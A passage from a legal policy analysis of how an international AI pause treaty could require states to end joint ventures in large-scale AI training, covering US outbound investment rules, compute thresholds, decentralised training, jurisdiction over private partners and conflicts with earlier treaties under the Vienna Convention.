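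### How Congress and the Treasury revised the rule

Part 850 rested on an executive order until the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), which became law on 18 December 2025, gave it a statutory basis. Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4589* reproduces the Act's definitions. The joint-venture clause matches Part 850's almost word for word, and the law firm Covington (2025) calls the two definitions of a covered transaction "essentially identical". Congress did not define "joint venture" either.

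The Act mainly adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and "Venezuela under the regime of Nicolas Maduro Moros" to the countries of concern, and hypersonic systems and high-performance computing to the covered technologies. It leaves the compute thresholds to the Treasury, which has until 13 March 2027 to issue new regulations, according to Mondaq's *COINS Act Codifies And Expands Outbound Investment Rules*. The Venezuelan entry is out of date because the United States recognised a new head of state there in March 2026, and her government is not on the list, according to the National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026).

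The Treasury published its proposal on 26 October 2026. If adopted, it would replace the AI compute thresholds and the tests of military or other use with a broader ban on investment in developing any "super intelligence", according to the National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

The term is misleading to readers of the pause treaties. Mayer Brown's *Treasury Releases Proposed Rule To Implement COINS Act* (2026) explains that the proposal uses it for most forms of AI, not only systems far more capable than people. Akin's *Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026) adds that the ban would extend to companies that build applications on someone else's model, if the application enhances or extends what the model can do.

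Joint ventures would remain covered. Lawyers disagree about whether the new Part 851 would replace Part 850 or apply alongside it. Comments are due by 7 December 2026, and the existing thresholds apply in the meantime.

A ban without thresholds is easier to administer because nobody has to measure a training run. The United States can maintain such a broad ban because it applies to partners from only a few countries. A pause treaty without a threshold would end joint AI work among all its members, including work on weather forecasting and medical imaging.

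There is little evidence yet of how often Part 850 applies. In estimating the rule's costs, the Treasury assumed at most 318 notifiable transactions a year but said the real number would probably be lower. It received roughly 100 notifications in the first 21 months, across all three technologies. Investors may have stayed away from China, structured their deals to avoid the rule, or failed to report them, and the total does not distinguish between these possibilities.

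### Measuring a training run

A compute threshold is useful only if officials can estimate how much compute a training run uses. For most language models, they can estimate this from the number of parameters, or weights, and the number of training tokens. Processing one token takes two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more per weight. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens.

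The formula is approximate. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, so only those weights count. Developers may also repeat some calculations to save memory, which adds operations the formula leaves out. These errors matter little when a run is far from a threshold, but partners near one would have an incentive to choose the most favourable counting method.

The table applies the formula to five models that several contributors trained together or over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) provides the figures for Covenant-72B, INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, and *Agora* (2026) provides those for Pluralis-8B.

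| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |

All five are above the Monitored Threshold and below the Strict Threshold. BLOOM has the most parameters but not the most compute, because its developers trained it on fewer tokens per parameter. This is a reason to prefer FLOP to the parameter count in the 2023 competition brief.

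### Hard cases

In February 2025 OpenAI and SoftBank announced a Japanese company, owned equally by the two sides, to sell AI services to businesses. It has partners from two states, pooled resources and shared control, so a treaty using a narrow definition with no test of scale would require it to close. Under the functional definition, it may stay open as long as it does no large-scale research.

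The company might still fine-tune models for its customers. The draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site limits post-training, the training done after a model's initial training, to 10^23 FLOP per run. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that allows about 170 billion tokens. Few customers have that much text, so ordinary fine-tuning would stay well below the limit.

More than a thousand researchers from dozens of countries took part in BigScience, the collaboration that trained BLOOM in 2022. The company Hugging Face coordinated the work, and the French state provided time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. BigScience had no common company and no profit to divide, so it would fall outside both USCBC's definition and the Treasury's plain English meaning.

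The functional definition fits it better because the participants pooled labour, data and computing, and working groups made many of the technical choices. It is doubtful that each of a thousand volunteers shared control, but the main institutions probably did.

Whether BigScience counts then depends on its scale. Its model, BLOOM, has about 350 times the 500 million parameters that the 2023 brief would have allowed. At 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, BLOOM is also above the level at which Part 850 requires notification, but well under the Strict Threshold. A duty that started at the Monitored Threshold would therefore end a second project like BigScience, while one that started at the Strict Threshold would not.

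The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is a public body, established under EU law, that buys supercomputers and allocates time on them to researchers. Its members are the European Union, European countries and associations of private companies. It meets even a narrow definition of an international joint venture because it has legal personality, several states as members, a common budget and a governing board.

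EuroHPC's machines are powerful enough to train large AI models. JUPITER, in Germany, has about 24,000 chips, each roughly as fast as an H100, and at 40% of their peak speed they would perform 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day. But most of EuroHPC's users are not training such models, and ending it because one user might would also stop research on climate and materials.

It makes sense to treat the research project as the joint venture, rather than the body that owns the machine. If a German institute and a Turkish company won time on the supercomputer JUPITER to train a model together, their project would be the joint venture. EuroHPC, which owns JUPITER, would have to refuse them the time but could otherwise continue operating.

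In July 2025 the British company Nscale and the Norwegian company Aker announced a jointly owned data centre near Narvik, with OpenAI as its planned first customer. The owners would supply electricity and chips, and customers would decide what to train. Because the venture itself would do no research, it looks like a very large cloud rental, and the treaty's rules on chips are a better way to control it than the duty to end joint ventures.

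Partners could disguise a contribution as a rental. If a data centre charged a token price, accepted shares in the customer as payment or had a right to the finished weights, its owners would have a stake in the research. A treaty could count such a supplier as a partner and exempt one that charged a market price.

Part 850 separately prohibits Americans from entering a joint venture with a Chinese partner if the venture installs or sells a supercomputer above a stated speed, even if it does no AI research. Treaty drafters who want to stop the joint building of very large data centres could also write a separate clause, so that they would not have to define "research" to include construction.

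**Decentralised training.** Some groups now train models over the internet on computers owned by many people. Lidin and colleagues described Covenant-72B in March 2026 as the largest such training run to date, and it is probably still the largest publicly known. Anyone could join or leave, but each participant was expected to supply at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Software scored the contributions, selected which ones to use and rewarded participants through a blockchain, a shared public ledger.

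The resulting model was competitive with Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, on a set of standard tests. It is far behind the leading models of 2026, and its training run used only about an eighth as much compute as DeepSeek-R1. But the run was large enough to need approval under MIRI's draft.

It is unclear whether the training run was a joint venture. The participants pooled computing power but had little control over the research. The organisers chose the model, data and training settings, and changed the settings during the run. A participant who supplied chips for a reward was closer to a paid supplier than to a partner. Open participation also makes it hard to show which states the contributors came from.

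*Agora* describes a still looser arrangement. In 2026, 330 contributors trained Pluralis-8B over 40 days, mostly on consumer graphics chips. During that time, 669 machines joined and 607 left. According to *Agora*, no single entity owned or coordinated the cluster, though operators owned a few of the machines.

The test of shared control works badly here because it becomes harder to identify anyone who shares control as the participants spread it more widely. Removing the test would make every paid supplier a partner. It would probably be better to treat the organisers as the partners and rely on the general training limit for everyone else. MIRI's draft also lists decentralised training methods as Restricted Research, so the agency could ban work on them regardless of the legal relationship between the people involved.

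### Adding partners' shares together

Suppose three partners in three countries train one model together, and each performs 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Each partner's share is well under the Strict Threshold, but the model's total of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP exceeds it. If each government looks only at the partner on its own territory, none finds a violation.

Covenant-72B shows how partners can divide the work. The participants begin with identical copies of the model. Each trains its copy on its own data for 30 steps, then sends the others a compressed record of how the weights changed. They all average the changes they receive and apply the result, which makes their copies identical again, and the cycle repeats. A log from one participant's chips records only that participant's calculations, although its copy of the model incorporates the results of everyone's.

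The partners could also take turns. The first trains the model for 4 × 10^23 FLOP and sends the weights to the second, who continues training and passes them to the third. The partners' computers don't need to be in contact during training.

MIRI's draft does not clearly add these shares together. It defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", so three partners who train the same parameters are arguably carrying out one process. But the draft forbids each member to conduct runs above the limit or to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct them. Each partner could say that it conducted only a third of the run, and partners who took turns could say that there were three separate runs.

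The last argument has a weakness, because a run that follows a model's pre-training is post-training, which has the lower limit of 10^23 FLOP. The second and third partners would have to argue that pre-training was still going on. But partners can also split post-training to stay under the lower limit. If three partners fine-tune an existing model one after another with 9 × 10^22 FLOP each, each stays under 10^23, though together they use 2.7 × 10^23.

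Reporting would catch some divided runs. In the three-country example, each share is above 10^22, so the agency would receive three reports, each with the training code, and could notice that they described the same model. But just over a hundred partners, each slightly below 10^22, could together pass 10^24 without any of them having to report. Pluralis-8B had 330 contributors, so a group of that size can train a model, though their run was about forty times too small to reach the Strict Threshold.

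The draft already adds up chips in different places if they are "networked to perform workloads together", and its limit for a "covered chip cluster" is a combined capacity of 16 H100s. Drafters could extend this to computation by stating that all operations used to train a model count towards its total, whoever performs them and wherever the chips are. Part 850 comes close to this because its thresholds refer to the computing power used to train the system, not any partner's share.

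The rule would need limits. Three partners who each train an unrelated model of 4 × 10^23 FLOP have not built anything above the threshold, so their totals should stay separate unless they later merge the models. The answer is less clear when one partner trains a model on text generated by another partner's model. Some of the value of the earlier computation passes to the new model, but counting that computation would also require counting the computation behind any AI-generated text that a developer took from the internet.

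Suppose three partners take turns training a model under a limit of 10^24. After the first two contribute 4 × 10^23 each, the total is 8 × 10^23, and the third can add only 2 × 10^23 without exceeding the limit. If the duty applied only once the total had passed 10^24, the first two partners could argue that their work was lawful when they did it, and the third that its share was small. The partners should therefore have to declare the planned total before training starts, and each State Party should have to withdraw its partner if that total is over the limit.

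## Whether the duty binds companies, universities and individuals

A termination duty would bind only the states that joined the treaty. Companies, universities and researchers cannot join, so a state has to pass a national law before its regulators or courts can hold them to the duty. Lawyers have found exceptions to each part of this reasoning, though few of these exceptions would help much with AI ventures.

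### Exceptions to the rule

The Security Council's order on North Korea bound even UN members that had no vote on it, but governments still had to apply it to companies.

A company is less obviously separate from a state that owns it. In 1952 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles disputes between states, ruled that Iran's oil concession to the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was not a treaty with Britain, even though the British government owned most of the company's shares. The Court held that the concession was only a contract between a government and a foreign company. By the same reasoning, a state-owned AI laboratory would not become a party to a pause treaty merely because its owner had joined.

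Some legal systems need no separate statute to bind private parties. In the Netherlands, sufficiently precise treaty provisions can bind people once the government has published them. European Union regulations bind companies in every member state, and the EU used one to apply the North Korean sanctions. But courts rarely punish anyone under a text that names no penalty, so even these systems need national rules on penalties.

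International law does place some duties directly on individuals. The Nuremberg tribunal convicted people, not states, and the International Criminal Court (ICC) can try people for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. A note to If Anyone Builds It's *Article IX*, part of the draft treaty on the book's companion site, suggests extending crimes against humanity to a researcher who "deliberately seeks to develop ASI at the expense of the people of Earth". (ASI is artificial superintelligence. The note dates the ICC's founding statute to 1988, but states adopted it in 1998.)

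This would be a weak way to enforce a termination duty. A crime against humanity currently requires a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, so ICC members would have to amend the statute, and the change would not cover the nationals or territory of members that rejected it. The United States, China and Russia are not members. A researcher who sincerely expected superintelligence to benefit everyone would also have an obvious defence under the note's wording. The court can try only human beings, so the company that employed the researcher could carry on.

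Proposals to give companies direct duties have made little progress. In 2003 a UN sub-commission approved a set of human rights norms for business, but a year later its parent body declared that the text had no legal standing. An African Union protocol of 2014 would let a regional court try companies for crimes, but it has not entered into force because too few states have ratified it.

The law of the sea offers a more practical model. The UN convention forbids any state or "natural or juridical person" to appropriate the deep seabed, and a mining company needs both a contract with the International Seabed Authority and a state to sponsor it. An AI agency could likewise require developers to sign a contract before it approved their training runs. The contract could oblige them to leave prohibited joint ventures, but it would not bind a developer that never applied for approval.

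### From treaty text to penalty

For most private partners, the duty would take effect in four steps:

1. The treaty obliges each State Party to prohibit people and organisations from maintaining an international joint venture in large-scale AI research after a certain date.
2. The state's legislature passes a statute that defines these ventures, makes it an offence to stay in one, and gives a regulator the power to demand records.
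3. The regulator finds a venture and orders the partner within its reach to leave. The partner can appeal.
4. If the partner stays, the regulator fines it or revokes its licence, or a prosecutor takes it to court.

Until the statute is in force, a company can usually stay in the venture without breaking any law, even if its government is already in breach of the treaty.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a good model for the first two steps. OPCW's *Article VII*, published by the organisation that administers the Convention, requires each State Party to "prohibit natural and legal persons" on its territory, or anywhere else under its jurisdiction, from doing what the Convention forbids the state to do. Natural persons are individuals, and legal persons include companies and most universities. The state must back this prohibition with criminal law. It must also not permit such activity in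 any place under its control, which could include foreign territory its army occupies.

The duty covers people on a state's territory regardless of nationality, as the Italian research institute IAI pointed out in its analysis of the Convention's draft. A foreign researcher in State A would be subject to A's law just as a local one would. A state must also apply its criminal law to its own nationals abroad, but this part of Article VII covers only natural persons. If a company from State A made chemical weapons in State B, A would have to be able to prosecute any of its citizens who took part, but not necessarily the company. A pause treaty should extend this clause to companies and universities, since they own most of the chips and model weights.

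The nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996, which is not in force, uses similar wording. According to an analysis of its Article III, the purpose is to extend the state's own prohibitions to private individuals and corporations. Drafters could not simply copy this method for a termination duty, because a state's duty to "end joint ventures" is not a prohibition that a statute can extend to companies. They would do better to forbid states to open, maintain or operate these ventures, as resolution 2375 did, and then extend that prohibition to everyone else.

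The AI drafts are less exact about private partners. Article IX of the draft on the book's site requires each member to create or empower a domestic agency, to penalise people and organisations that conduct Restricted Research, and to change its statutes where necessary. It does not expressly give the agency power to order a partner out of a venture. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* leaves each state to impose "its own regulations" on developers under its jurisdiction. One clause adds that civilian developers "will be required to share evidence" of dangerous development. This reads like a direct duty on companies, but a company probably would not have to share anything until its own government passed a law requiring it.

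A court may read a statute narrowly even if it faithfully implements a treaty. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors used the American chemical weapons statute against a woman who had spread toxic chemicals on a rival's door knob, car and mailbox. The statute's broad wording closely followed that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly meant it to cover a local assault. A legislature that wanted its AI statute to apply to universities and unpaid collaborators would be wise to name them.

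### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) created similar duties without a new treaty. All states must not support non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" against such attempts and against anyone who assists or finances them, secure dangerous materials, and control their export. Ahlström, in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, described this as non-proliferation "by means of international legislation", but the duties fall on governments. Chatham House, a British policy institute, expected the resolution to affect mainly non-state actors if states carried out their obligations.

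The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". A pause treaty should not borrow this definition, because a state outside the treaty could authorise a private laboratory's training run. The laboratory could then claim that it was no longer a non-state actor, and a State Party's companies could keep working with it.

The resolution is also vague about conduct abroad. According to Nautilus Institute's *The UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, it requires states to criminalise possession wherever the person is. But the paragraph on criminal laws does not mention nationals abroad, and it lets states act "in accordance with their national procedures". A government could therefore plausibly claim that a law limited to its own territory is enough.

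### How fully states have complied

By the end of July 2025, 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, 166 of its 193 members had reported a law to carry it out, according to OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Only 130 of those laws covered all seven basic measures, which include prohibitions, penalties and coverage of conduct abroad. The other 27 members had reported no law, and only nine had answered the latest request for information.

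132 members reported full coverage of conduct abroad, only ten more than in 2013. These figures are self-reported, and some members described less legislation than in earlier years, which the OPCW attributes partly to poor record-keeping.

By contrast, 192 members had named a National Authority, the office that deals with the OPCW. Naming one is easier than passing a law, because in a country with little chemical industry the Authority can be one or two people in an existing department. In a country with more industry, the Authority has more to do. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act annual report 2025* describes the online database that the British Authority runs for organisations to make their declarations.

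Countries are slower still to update their laws. In 2019 the members added new nerve agents to the Convention's list of the most tightly controlled chemicals, with effect from June 2020. Five years later, only 82 members had updated their national law or had a law that changed automatically. Most of the rest had not acted or had not told the OPCW. An AI treaty would probably have to change its thresholds more often than the Convention changes its list. If each legislature copied 10^24 FLOP into its statute and the treaty's members then lowered the limit, ventures above the new limit could stay lawful in some countries for years. A statute that referred to "the limit currently in force under the treaty" would avoid most of this delay, though some constitutions may not allow it.

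The figures for resolution 1540 look better but are less informative, because they count reports to the UN and don't measure whether anyone enforces the law. The Council asked for first reports by October 2004, but eight states had still not sent one in August 2025, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025). The number that had reported was still 185 in March 2026, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). The committee's experts have limited freedom to check enforcement. There were six of them instead of nine in March, and Russia and the United States disagreed over how closely the committee should supervise them.

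A venture needs only one country without a law against it, so high average compliance gives little assurance. States without a chemical weapons law may have few chemical plants, but a state with no AI industry could still register a company or rent out a data centre.

### Which state may regulate a venture

Under international law, a state can forbid its citizens to do something anywhere in the world, but it cannot send police into another country to enforce the ban without that country's consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, set out this limit in the *Lotus* case in 1927.

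Territory is the strongest ground for regulating a venture. The state where the chips are can order the operator to disconnect them without knowing who owns the model, and its police can enter the building if the operator refuses.

A state can regulate its citizens abroad on the basis of nationality, but to enforce its rules it may have to wait until they come home or collect fines from property they have left behind. Some countries include this jurisdiction in their weapons laws. Botswana's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)* Act has a section on extraterritorial jurisdiction and another that removes official capacity and superior orders as defences. A similar rule in an AI statute would stop an engineer from arguing in her defence that the laboratory's director had told her to continue.

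A company's nationality usually depends on where it is incorporated. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the ICJ held that Belgium could not bring a claim for a Canadian company merely because most of its shareholders were Belgian. The case concerned a state's right to protect a company, not its power to regulate one, but governments often rely on the same distinction between a company and its shareholders when another country gives orders to their companies. The position is simpler if a university in State A runs a campus in State B without incorporating it there, because A can give orders to the university itself.

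Governments dispute whether a parent company's home state may also regulate the company's foreign subsidiaries. In 1965 the United States told the American company Fruehauf to stop its French subsidiary from supplying trailers bound for China. The subsidiary's French directors went to court in France, and the court appointed a temporary administrator to carry out the contract. In 1982 a Dutch court ordered Sensor Nederland, another American-owned company, to deliver equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline despite a US export ban.

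A state has a better case if it gives the order to the parent company. The US outbound investment rule takes this approach by requiring an American company to take all reasonable steps to stop a foreign company it controls from making an investment that the rule would prohibit for an American. This still puts pressure on the subsidiary, but the legal duty falls on someone within American jurisdiction. A pause treaty would need to define control. *ACIA-Section A*, part of an ASEAN investment agreement, treats an investor as controlling a company if it has the power to name most of the directors or "otherwise to legally direct its actions". A parent with that power could hardly claim that it could not intervene.

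States that joined the treaty could consent in advance to each other's orders to parent companies. This would remove much of the dispute among them, but states outside the treaty would not have given that consent.

### When a state answers for private conduct

If a company secretly stays in a joint venture after its government has passed the law and appointed a regulator, whether the state has broken the treaty depends partly on how closely the state was involved. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its articles on state responsibility (2001). Courts often treat the articles as a statement of existing law, although they are not a treaty.

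Under the articles, a ministry's conduct counts as the state's own, even if its officials exceeded their instructions. The conduct of a private body, such as a company licensed to inspect data centres, also counts when it uses governmental powers that the law has given it. Other private conduct counts if the state instructs, directs or controls it, or later adopts it as its own. State ownership alone does not make conduct the state's. If a state-owned fund invests in a laboratory to make money, the investment is probably not the state's act, but it probably is if the government used its shares in the fund to make it invest. Public universities are harder to classify, because some countries make them part of the state and others make them independent.

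The ICJ applies the test of control strictly. In 2007 it held that Serbia was not responsible for committing the genocide at Srebrenica, because Serbia neither gave the instructions for the killings nor had effective control of the operation. But it found that Serbia had broken its separate duty to prevent genocide, because Serbia had influence over the killers and did nothing. Similarly, a State Party might break a treaty by ignoring a private AI venture, even if it has no control over the venture.

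The duty to prevent is usually one of diligence, which means that a state must make a serious effort with the means it has but does not guarantee success. Suppose a company hides 200 H100 chips in a warehouse and trains a model for a foreign partner. At 40% of peak speed, the chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about five months. The government could argue that it had done enough if it had monitored chip sales and investigated reports of unusual electricity use, but not if it had received an engineer's warning in the first week and left it unread.

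Voluntary promises from companies would not be enough. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that a state sponsoring a mining company must use laws and administrative measures, not just a contract, to make the company meet its obligations.

Article I of the draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site does not make clear whether its duty to "prevent" superintelligence requires success or only diligent effort. A termination duty could avoid this ambiguity by setting two standards. States would have to end every venture that they or their agencies had joined, with no excuse for failure, but would only have to use all reasonable means to end private ones. Because this would give governments an incentive to move their ventures into nominally private companies, the first standard should also cover any partner that acts on a government's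 instructions.

### One venture in four states

Suppose a parent company in State A owns a subsidiary in State B. A group of researchers from State C have moved to B and share control of a project with the subsidiary under a contract. They plan to train a model using 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice MIRI's Strict Threshold, on chips they rent in State D. The joint venture is between the subsidiary and the researchers. The data centre in D is only a supplier, provided it charges a market price.

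If all four states have joined the treaty and passed the necessary laws, each can give a different order:

| State | Who receives the order | What the state can order | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Parent company | Stop funding the project and use its votes to withdraw the subsidiary | Close a company registered in B |
| B | Subsidiary, and researchers while they are in B | End the contract and the research | Switch off chips in D |
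| C | Researchers, as its nationals | Leave the project | Arrest them in B |
| D | Data centre | Cut off access and keep the usage records | End the contract between the partners |

B has the main responsibility because both partners are there, but D can stop the training fastest. Each might wait for the other, especially if D earns money from the data centre and B hopes to keep the laboratory. The treaty could require D to suspend access within days of a request and give B longer to end the contract. B would also need the data centre's records, so a pause treaty would need the same rule as the Chemical Weapons Convention, which obliges its members to give each other legal assistance with national enforcement.

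If B is outside the treaty, nobody can be sure of ending the joint venture. D can still cut off the chips, which stops the run unless the partners rent others in B or another outside state. A can order the parent to withdraw its money and staff and vote for the subsidiary's withdrawal. But the subsidiary's directors may be required by B's law to keep the company going, and a court in B could support them, as the French court did in the Fruehauf case. The parent could also comply by selling its shares, which would leave the project running under a new owner.

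C can order its researchers to leave if its law applies to nationals abroad. For comparison, 61 of the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have not reported laws that fully cover their nationals abroad. Researchers with family or property in C may obey. Others may decide never to return, and B could offer them citizenship.

A, C and D would do better to act on the same day, because a warning from one of them would give the partners time to copy the model weights to B. Even then, A, C and D can withdraw only the money, some of the people and the rented chips.

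### An international organisation as partner

A partner might also be an international organisation, which states create by treaty and which has its own legal personality. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, has more than twenty member states and is immune from the courts of its hosts, Switzerland and France. If an organisation like CERN joined an AI venture, a State Party could not simply serve it with a regulator's order, even if its computers were on that state's territory.

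The definition proposed earlier requires partners from at least two states, so it does not quite fit an international organisation, which belongs to no single state. A treaty could count the organisation as coming from each of its member states. A joint project between the organisation and any university would then be international, wherever the university was.

As members of the organisation, States Parties could still vote against the project, refuse to pay for it or, as a last resort, leave. A majority could normally end the project, but a few States Parties among many outside states could not. The termination duty should therefore require each State Party to vote against the project and withhold its money, rather than guarantee that the organisation will withdraw. States also could not escape the duty by moving a prohibited venture into an organisation. Under the International Law Commission's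 separate articles on international organisations (2011), a state is responsible if it avoids its own obligation by causing an organisation to do what the state may not.

The organisation could also join the treaty itself, as the EU has joined many others. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* is open for signature only by states, so that clause would have to change. The draft would also need an exemption for the international agency it provides for, which would research highly powerful AI systems and might eventually show that it could build them safely. Several governments would jointly fund and control that research, so a termination duty with no exemption could require them to close the treaty's own agency.

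## Partners in states that have not joined the treaty

A pause treaty cannot oblige an outside state to close a joint venture. Under Article 34 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without its consent. If a ministry in a State Party shares a laboratory with a ministry in an outside state, the State Party can recall its researchers, stop paying and refuse to send more chips, but the other ministry can continue with the staff, money and chips it has left.

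### Consent without membership

An outside state can accept a single duty without joining the treaty. Under Article 35 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a provision binds an outside state if the members intend it to and the state "expressly accepts that obligation in writing". The state could, for example, agree to end its joint ventures but refuse chip inspections. Under Article 37, any later change to the obligation normally requires the consent of both the members and the outside state. If the treaty's agency lowered the training limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, the outside state could keep joint ventures that fall between the two limits, unless its written acceptance covered future changes.

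Article 36 sets a looser rule for rights. It presumes that an outside state accepts a right that a treaty offers, but a state that uses the right must meet its conditions. The members could let outside states rent time in monitored data centres on condition that they withdraw from joint ventures above the limit, but this condition would not bind a state that never rented the time.

Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, would need a special arrangement because most governments do not recognise it as a state. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site, suggests the approach already used for nuclear controls. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared that it considers itself bound by its principles. It also admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under an agreement with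 the agency and the United States.

Under Article 38, a treaty rule can still bind outside states if it becomes customary law, which happens when states generally follow it and regard it as legally required. This usually takes years, and a state that objects from the start can normally stay exempt.

### Conflicting promises to two partners

Suppose States A and B have joined the pause treaty and State C has not. Some years earlier, A signed a research treaty with B and another with C. Each research treaty commits its two members to run a joint AI laboratory, and also covers student exchanges and a shared telescope. Each laboratory now plans a training run of 10^25 FLOP.

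The treaty between A and B causes little trouble. Under Article 59, an earlier treaty ends if all its parties conclude a later one on the same subject and either they meant the later treaty to govern the matter or the two treaties cannot be applied together. A and B have both joined the pause treaty, but their research treaty probably survives because the exchanges and the telescope can continue. Under Article 30, the research treaty then applies only to the extent that it is compatible with the pause treaty, so the commitment to the laboratory lapses.

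Both articles require the treaties to concern the "same subject-matter". In 2006 a study group of the International Law Commission suggested testing this by asking whether carrying out one treaty affects carrying out the other. A general science treaty and a pause treaty would clearly meet that test if one required a laboratory that the other forbade, though a lawyer might object that their subjects differ.

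Article 59 does not apply between A and C because C never concluded the later pause treaty. Under Article 30(4)(b), when one state belongs to both treaties and the other to only one, the treaty they share governs their relations. A and C share only the research treaty, so A still has a duty to C to keep the laboratory open, even though it also has a duty to B under the pause treaty to close it.

A therefore has to break one of its promises. The Vienna Convention does not rank them, and Article 30(5) leaves A responsible for whichever it breaks. Article 27 bars A from using its own domestic law as an excuse. A Security Council order like the one on North Korea would take priority over the research treaty, but a pause treaty would not.

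A state could argue that new evidence about the dangers of AI had changed the circumstances in which it signed a research treaty. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this argument only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Hungary made a similar argument after it abandoned the dam project in its 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia. The International Court of Justice rejected it in 1997, partly because advances in environmental knowledge had not been completely unforeseeable. A government that signed an AI research treaty in 2026 would have an even weaker case because it had already heard many public warnings.

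### Leaving or changing the earlier treaty

A's simplest solution is to leave its research treaty with C lawfully. Many such treaties let either side withdraw after a fixed notice period. If this one has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 lets A leave only if the two states meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A must then give at least twelve months' notice. A science agreement arguably qualifies, since few governments intend to promise cooperation forever. But Article 44 normally requires A to leave the whole treaty, so A would also lose the telescope.

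The notice period may be longer than the wind-down period. The Security Council allowed 120 days for closing joint ventures with North Koreans, and Barnett and Abeyta give members the same time to move their larger chip clusters into monitored sites. If a termination duty also allowed 120 days, and A gave C a year's notice on the day the duty began, A's obligations would conflict for about the last eight months of the notice period. A could avoid this by giving notice before it ratified the pause treaty. The treaty could also allow more time for ventures with outside states, as long as they did no training above the limit in the meantime.

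C might prefer to suspend the laboratory agreement, which Article 57 allows at any time if both sides consent. Under Article 72, they must then avoid acts that would obstruct its resumption. Suspension suits a pause because the partners could restart their work if the treaty's members later judged it safe. However, if C wants the training run now, A will probably have to offer something in return.

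EU members with this kind of conflict are covered by Article 351 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which preserves their earlier treaties with outside countries but requires them to take "all appropriate steps" to remove any incompatibility. Portugal had shipping agreements with Angola and Yugoslavia that reserved cargo for the partners' fleets. In 2000 the European Court of Justice held that Portugal should have ended the agreements if it could not renegotiate them. Under a similar clause in a pause treaty, A would have to give up its promise to C, though C could still have a claim against A.

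Governments now negotiating research treaties could prevent the conflict by adding one sentence. Under Article 30(2), if a treaty states that it is subject to an earlier or later treaty, that other treaty prevails. A and C could make their research treaty subject to any later agreement on AI training that either joined. C would then have accepted the pause treaty's priority without joining it.

### The ban on helping "anyone"

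Negotiators have often tried to limit what outside states can obtain from a treaty's members. Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids members to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the Convention prohibits to a State Party. This applies whether or not the outside state is breaking a rule that binds it. Under similar wording, A could not help C's laboratory with a run of 10^25 FLOP even if the run was legal in C.

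The NPT's ban on assistance is narrower. Article I, which Barnett and Abeyta quote, forbids nuclear-armed members from assisting "any non-nuclear-weapon State" in acquiring nuclear weapons. It does not mention help between nuclear-armed states, and the United States and Britain have cooperated on warhead design since 1958. If a pause treaty banned assistance only to countries without advanced AI, it would similarly allow members to help the most capable partners.

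By July 2025, Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were the only UN members outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. The ban on assistance can explain only part of this, since the Convention also restricts trade in listed chemicals with outside states. The ban also did not stop all useful supplies. Between 2002 and 2006, Germany, a member, approved the export of more than a hundred tonnes of chemicals to Syria, which had not yet joined. The chemicals have civilian uses but can also help to make sarin. The German government later said that, as far as it knew, Syria had used them for civilian purposes.

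AI research would raise this problem more often, because the same chips and engineers can serve a hospital project or a prohibited training run. A ban on assistance works best when the exporter can find out what the recipient is doing, but a state outside the treaty has no duty to admit inspectors.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade limits

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade with states that have not joined, regardless of the buyer's or seller's intent. The original *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), gave members one year to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from any non-member. From 1993 it also prohibited developing countries that had joined on special terms from exporting the chemicals to non-members. Members later extended the import ban to more groups of chemicals, according to UNEP's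 amended text.

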